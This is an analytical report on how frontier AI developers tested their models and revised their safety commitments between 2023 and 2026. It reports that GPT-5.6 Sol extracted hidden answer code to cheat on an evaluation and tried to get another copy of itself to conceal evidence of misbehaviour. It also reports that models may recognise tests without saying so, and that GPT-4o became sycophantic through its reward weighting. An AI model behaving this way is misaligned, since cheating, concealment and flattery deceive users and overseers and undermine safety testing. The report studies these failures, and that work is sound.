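The evidence of time pressure from 2026 is firmer because it comes from a developer writing about itself. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included a passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure" and acknowledged that its staff had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, could have used that access to influence the measurement of its own abilities. The admission shows that haste weakened a check, but it does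 not show that the model interfered with the evaluation.

The earlier complaint about testing unfinished versions did not apply to every evaluation in 2026. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it had access to the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning. That access does not show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test the model.

### Models released before their safety documents

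Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

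A six-page card followed on 16 April. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card's safety information "meager", and that Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Whether Google broke a promise depends on what counts as a release. People could already use the model, but Google called it a preview. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report after making the 2.5 series generally available. The promises that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline either. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments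 and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

If Google did test the model before release, the quick launch delayed disclosure but not testing. The missing model card then made the model no more dangerous to its users, but for three weeks outsiders had no account of the tests to examine. Google had its benchmark results ready on launch day. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this order when a late launch hurts a company more than a late document does, although the safety results may have taken longer to write up.

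OpenAI also published the model card for Deep Research weeks after release, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 too short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. A weaker model may add little new risk, but this argument made the decision to publish a safety report depend on benchmark scores, which turned out to be less reliable than they looked.

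### User approval and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. In one stage of training, the company gives the model a prompt, collects several responses and scores them using a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

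The new signal was somewhat useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The change in weighting alone makes training push the model towards flattery, even though what users want and what each signal measures have stayed the same.

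OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process included no test for it.

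The company then had to decide whether to trust the good figures or the testers' vague unease. It launched the model because the users who tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The testers' position was a little like that of the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, because their impression conflicted with favourable data, but their doubts were milder and far less was at stake.

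This is the clearest case of a proxy overriding a safety judgement at an AI developer, because the company itself describes the decision. It was also partly a failure of measurement, since a sycophancy test might have quantified the testers' unease, while the approval data could not have. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a chatbot a thumbs-up for encouraging them to quit a job, then regret quitting a month later.

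The episode is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI mentions neither rivals nor a target for user growth in its review. The company looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but did not say how much they influenced its decision to launch.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, invite some users to try models early, and list known limitations when it announces an update. These promises address the failure well. But outsiders do not see the expert testers' reports, so they would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had overruled the testers again.

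### Publishing the best of many scores

Companies also compete for users' approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of opponents.

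*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. It reported 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

Suppose a developer's variants all have a true score of 1200, and luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tests one variant will score 1200 on average, while one that tests 27 and publishes the highest score will average about 1220 without having a better model. In practice the variants differ in quality too. The table shows the results if their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, and both the true scores and the luck are normally distributed.

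| Variants tested | Published score, identical variants | Published score, differing variants | True score of the chosen variant, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1208 | 1204 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1222 | 1211 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1228 | 1214 |

Half of the winner's lead is luck, as with the best-scoring thermostat supplier, and should shrink if visitors keep voting on the published model. The other half is a real improvement, at least at winning Arena votes.

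Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

A developer can also train its models on the Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, so they had more opportunity than most developers to train on it, though the experiment does not show that they did.

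Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these developers and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this. Their simulation of the benefit is also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 variants in another. The count of private variants and the experiment with identical copies do not depend on that simulation.

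These findings show that a rank on the leaderboard was a poor guide to quality, but not that Meta or Google did less safety work. The possible connection with safety is indirect. Arena votes measure immediate approval, so a developer that tunes its models to win them could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

### Faulty coding tests

Developers use coding benchmarks both to advertise their models and to judge how dangerous they are. OpenAI says that such results inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework. One of the most widely used benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It contains 500 real software problems, each of which three experts had independently reviewed. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests.

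The review left flawed problems in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

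Models had been trained on some of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

A test that rejects correct repairs understates a model's ability, while a memorised answer overstates it. An inflated score misleads customers, but a score that is too low is more dangerous for a safety framework.

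OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks.

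Some of the tests in the coding benchmark would accept an incomplete repair. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Poor measurement is enough to explain this case. OpenAI put considerable effort into checking both benchmarks and published findings that undermined its own advice. Still, developers relied on each benchmark for months before anyone found out how many of its tasks were faulty.

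### Scoring a model that cheats

Even a well-designed task can give an unclear result if the model cheats. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

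| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as robust. A model that steals an answer might have been unable to do the task, or stealing might have been quicker. Excluding those attempts avoids having to decide which, but it also removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the estimate in the middle row is so uncertain.

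METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, also placed the model below the lower "High" threshold. METR's conclusion may be correct, but its own measurement had failed, and it was relying partly on figures from the developer it was evaluating.

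OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Safety benchmarks that measured ability

If capability scores are unreliable, a developer might prefer to be judged on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether those benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They used a standard statistical technique to combine 26 chat models' results on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single ability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and their ranking by ability. A correlation of 1 means the orders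 are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

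Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA tested capability as much as the capability tests did. A developer could train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and noted that it can happen without intent to mislead.

A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever caused the improvement. But a good score is then poor evidence that the developer did any safety work beyond making the model more capable. A low correlation shows only that the benchmark measures something other than capability, which may not be safety.

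The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date. But the finding that more capable chat models were more sycophantic has held up. Ren and colleagues published it nine months before the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI could have known that the problem would not go away as its models improved, and that researchers already had a way to test for it.

### Models that recognise tests

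If a model can detect a test and behaves better during it, even a well-designed safety evaluation may reveal little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Similarly, a heater that ran cooler in the laboratory would pass its 500-hour test but might still cause a fire in a home.

One measure of whether a model can spot tests is how often it mentions in its reasoning that it might be in one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on this measure than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, meaning it mentioned tests less often. But Anthropic cautioned in its system card that further analysis, some of it by outsiders, suggested the new model could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The count is itself a proxy, and it can fall without the model getting any worse at spotting tests.

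METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. The model's cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since punishing bad intentions there could teach a model to hide them.

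For the same reason, METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. They might have become better behaved, or they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not think pre-release tests can distinguish the two explanations, and says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

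## How AI developers' written commitments changed, 2023 to 2026

A test for dangerous abilities protects people only if the developer acts on the result. Frontier AI developers began promising to do so in 2023, and several have since rewritten their promises. Most of the old versions are still available on company websites or in web archives, so outsiders can compare the wording.

### The first promises

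In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists them. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

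These commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Apple joined in July 2024.

In July 2023, OpenAI separately promised to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI that is much more capable than people. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2% of the new total.

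The first safety frameworks went further than the White House commitments because they specified what would happen if a model proved dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not follow its own safety procedures for it. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. A few days later, at the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

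### How far companies kept them

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for each requirement that it had shown it met in documents published by the end of 2024. The average score across 16 companies was 52%.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

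These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a high score relies on the company's own account. A low score does not establish a breach, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might guard its weights well but say little about it for fear of helping thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues add that the public record does not show clearly whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments.

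The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, as had Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. Seven of these twelve companies published their first version between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due. xAI's was only a draft, and the company published its first full version in August.

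In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the pledged 20%. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. The pledge set no yearly amounts and ran until 2027, so a slow start did not strictly break it, but disbanding the team made OpenAI much less likely to keep it.

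In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

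It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That reason is plausible, since a hurried test can miss an ability, but a three-day delay alone does not show that the interval had to double.

### How the wording changed

Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks. The table gives examples of the main kinds of weakening.

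| Change | Developer and date | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Anthropic, February 2026 | "maintain a list of capabilities that we think require significant investigation" | None |
| Dependence on rivals | Anthropic, February 2026 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
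| Weaker verb | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Lost number | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Lost number | xAI, June 2026 | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" |
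| Relocation | Anthropic, February 2026 | "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results" | In another document: controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
| Weaker consequence | Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in two steps. In October 2024 it replaced its general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put in place the safeguards a model required. Its account of that revision did not mention the change. The company still promised to pause the training of models that needed its third level of security, ASL-3, until that security was ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summed up the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate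 safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped the unconditional pause, along with a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. This time Anthropic announced that it was giving up commitments of this kind.

Some small changes in wording matter because of their timing. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote defining which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic disclosed the amendment and marked it in the text. It may have learned while preparing the safeguards that insiders were harder to stop than it had thought, but that would not show that the danger was smaller.

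### Clauses that depend on rivals

Between April 2025 and February 2026, three leading developers added terms that refer to their competitors. OpenAI's clause allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It listed the clause in the framework's changelog.

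Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already pose. Its previous framework had no such provision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in an appendix on competitors, commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic explained the change at length.

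Some of these clauses are easier to check than others. Outsiders can usually see when a rival has released a model, though they may struggle to judge its safeguards. They have much less insight into what a company believes about its lead.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose one company releases a model that could help 100 people build a weapon. A second company with a similar model can truthfully argue that its release adds almost no risk, because the same people could already use the first model. A third company can then make the same argument about the first two models. Each company's reasoning is sound when it decides, but the least careful company has set the standard for all three.

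### Vaguer verbs and lost numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind changed its wording from saying that a safety case "will be updated" to saying that it "may be updated", which lets the company decide whether new attacks require a new argument. In the same revision, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell from the text who should have reviewed a decision.

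In its trial framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The April 2025 version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. This change is not among the twelve items in the version's changelog.

Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" figure from its threshold, but the figure had followed "e.g.", so it was only an example of substantial acceleration, and the company had never promised to act at exactly that point. The other edits to the sentence probably matter more. Google DeepMind removed the dates that had fixed the baseline. It also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to one that "has been used" to do so. Under a literal reading, a model could now have the ability without crossing the threshold. In its announcement, the company said it had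 "sharpened" its definitions.

xAI's lost number had set a low bar. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure, and a model could have lied in 49% of cases and still passed. The replacement requires xAI to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety, which could be stricter in practice. But nobody outside xAI can now work out whether a model has failed.

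Anthropic also dropped a numerical trigger for assessing its models. Version 2.2 called for a full assessment when a model was notably better on risk-related tests, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It also required one after six months of improvements to the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The policy still calls for a published discussion of risk outside that schedule when a model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, but it no longer defines that difference numerically.

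Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

### Commitments that moved or changed without a new version

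When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed its commitments on security audits. Similar but less detailed wording appears in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document first published in December 2025. The audits may have continued unchanged, but Anthropic did not tell readers of the revised policy where to find the commitment. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance document, so outsiders can read its summary of the changes between versions but cannot check it.

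According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance document is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

Meta replaced its first framework in early 2025 but kept the version number, 1.1. The original applied to models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so it no longer covered a model that only equalled the best on the market.

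Meta did disclose the change in the last row of the table. The change is smaller than the two labels suggest, because the old text told staff to reduce such a model's risk to a moderate level, and the new text still forbids external release unless they have done so. Meta also added a requirement for strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu counts the change as a weakening because the default went from withholding the model to releasing it with safeguards, but notes that it strengthened the policy in other ways.

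xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the second, in August 2025, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A reader would have had to compare the two documents to find out.

### Commitments that became stronger

Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. When Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, it strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. Google DeepMind's revision that month strengthened ten and weakened six.

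Anthropic has also tightened some rules. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The February 2026 revision that removed the unconditional pause also introduced those risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, both are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

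Anthropic has met at least one roadmap goal early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned to build an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards, with results that would match the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounty. It finished in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. A goal like this commits the company to doing safety work, but not to holding back a model if the work fails.

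### How much of the change companies disclosed

To measure disclosure, Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it.

Suppose the heater company cuts its laboratory test from 500 hours to 100. The change is announced if the company gives the new figure in its update notice, partly announced if it says only that it has "updated its testing rules", and silent if it doesn't mention testing at all. Microsoft made a partly announced change when it replaced a promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months with a promise to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence", without saying whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

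Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes in its revision from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is (27 + 31) / 86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which leaves them out of the silent count, is 27 / 86, or 0.31.

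| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
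| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| xAI, four revisions together | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the accounts left out 64% of material changes on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. Longer accounts did not clearly leave out less. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and still omitted many changes. The best remedy seems to be a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

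Anthropic published a redline for version 3.1 of its policy and described the update as two minor clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. Anthropic may still be right about the policy as a whole, because Zhu's test applies to individual commitments, but readers needed the redline to find all five changes.

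Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, moved elsewhere or disappeared. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them all as strengthenings would lower it to about 48%. Neither figure measures overall safety, because a promise to pause training counts the same as a promise to hold a regular meeting. Zhu also counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings. Without those changes, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

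Companies disclosed weakenings less fully than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu thinks this pattern is better explained by organisations displaying good rules to outsiders than by structural secrecy, which would not make silence more likely in one direction. It could also arise innocently if the people who write changelogs are proudest of what they have added.

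### How reliable the count is

Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent re-coding. Zhu made the final decisions, but no other person coded the changes independently, which matters because Zhu also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested.

The models' codes agreed well with Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. In a sample of fifty changes, agreement on that question fell below the level at which researchers usually draw even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

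When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure is therefore less certain than its margin of error (26% to 35%) suggests. The rates also depend on how finely a document is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%.

Nobody has applied the same method to another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers disclose less than, say, drug companies do when they revise their internal rules. The study also cannot show what the companies intended or whether they behaved less safely after a revision. Its most reliable findings are the individual changes, because anyone can check them by comparing the old and new texts.

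### Scores for the frameworks

The frameworks scored low to begin with. Stelling and colleagues assessed all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the top score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better without solving open scientific problems.

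None of the twelve companies scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, it is hard to spot when a company later accepts more risk. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct. The scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues published Anthropic's score of 34% in December 2025, and the company replaced the scored policy two months later.

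The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies' practices as well as their frameworks in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of experts assigned the grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured, which may be true, but outsiders can grade only the work they can see.

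### The latest versions and what companies did

Zhu's list of versions runs to September 2026. The latest on it are:

| Developer | Latest version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | April 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2026 version | February 2026 |
| Meta | 2 | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | April 2026 |
| xAI | 2026 version | June 2026 |
| Naver | 2.0 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | July 2026 |

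Some of these commitments may have changed by December. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

The companies' conduct in late 2026 was in some respects more cautious than these revisions suggest. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By November it had paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also begun to require a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*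 (2026). OpenAI made these changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so they are better evidence that the company learned from an accident than that its framework can prevent one.

Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and raise its standards for alignment. Version 3.1 of its policy had made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, even when not required to.

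In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent voluntary measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. Until the company formalises them, its decision to delay one model gives the public no assurance that it will treat the next one the same way.

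## The case for dropping a commitment that rivals do not share

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, added a long defence of his own. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. Put together, the argument has five premises:

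1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, so no company can keep it low alone.
2. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful companies take the lead.
3. A company that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the industry.
4. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company will be tempted not to declare it crossed.
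5. The policy was always open to revision, so nobody should have taken the promise as permanent.

On this argument, a company should not promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, though it may still choose to pause. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a sound promise.

### What replaced the pause

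The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI, the company still commits on its own to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends that the industry protect model weights from theft by states and, at certain thresholds, give a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

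Anthropic's new risk reports also cover models that it uses only internally, if they could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. If the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost.

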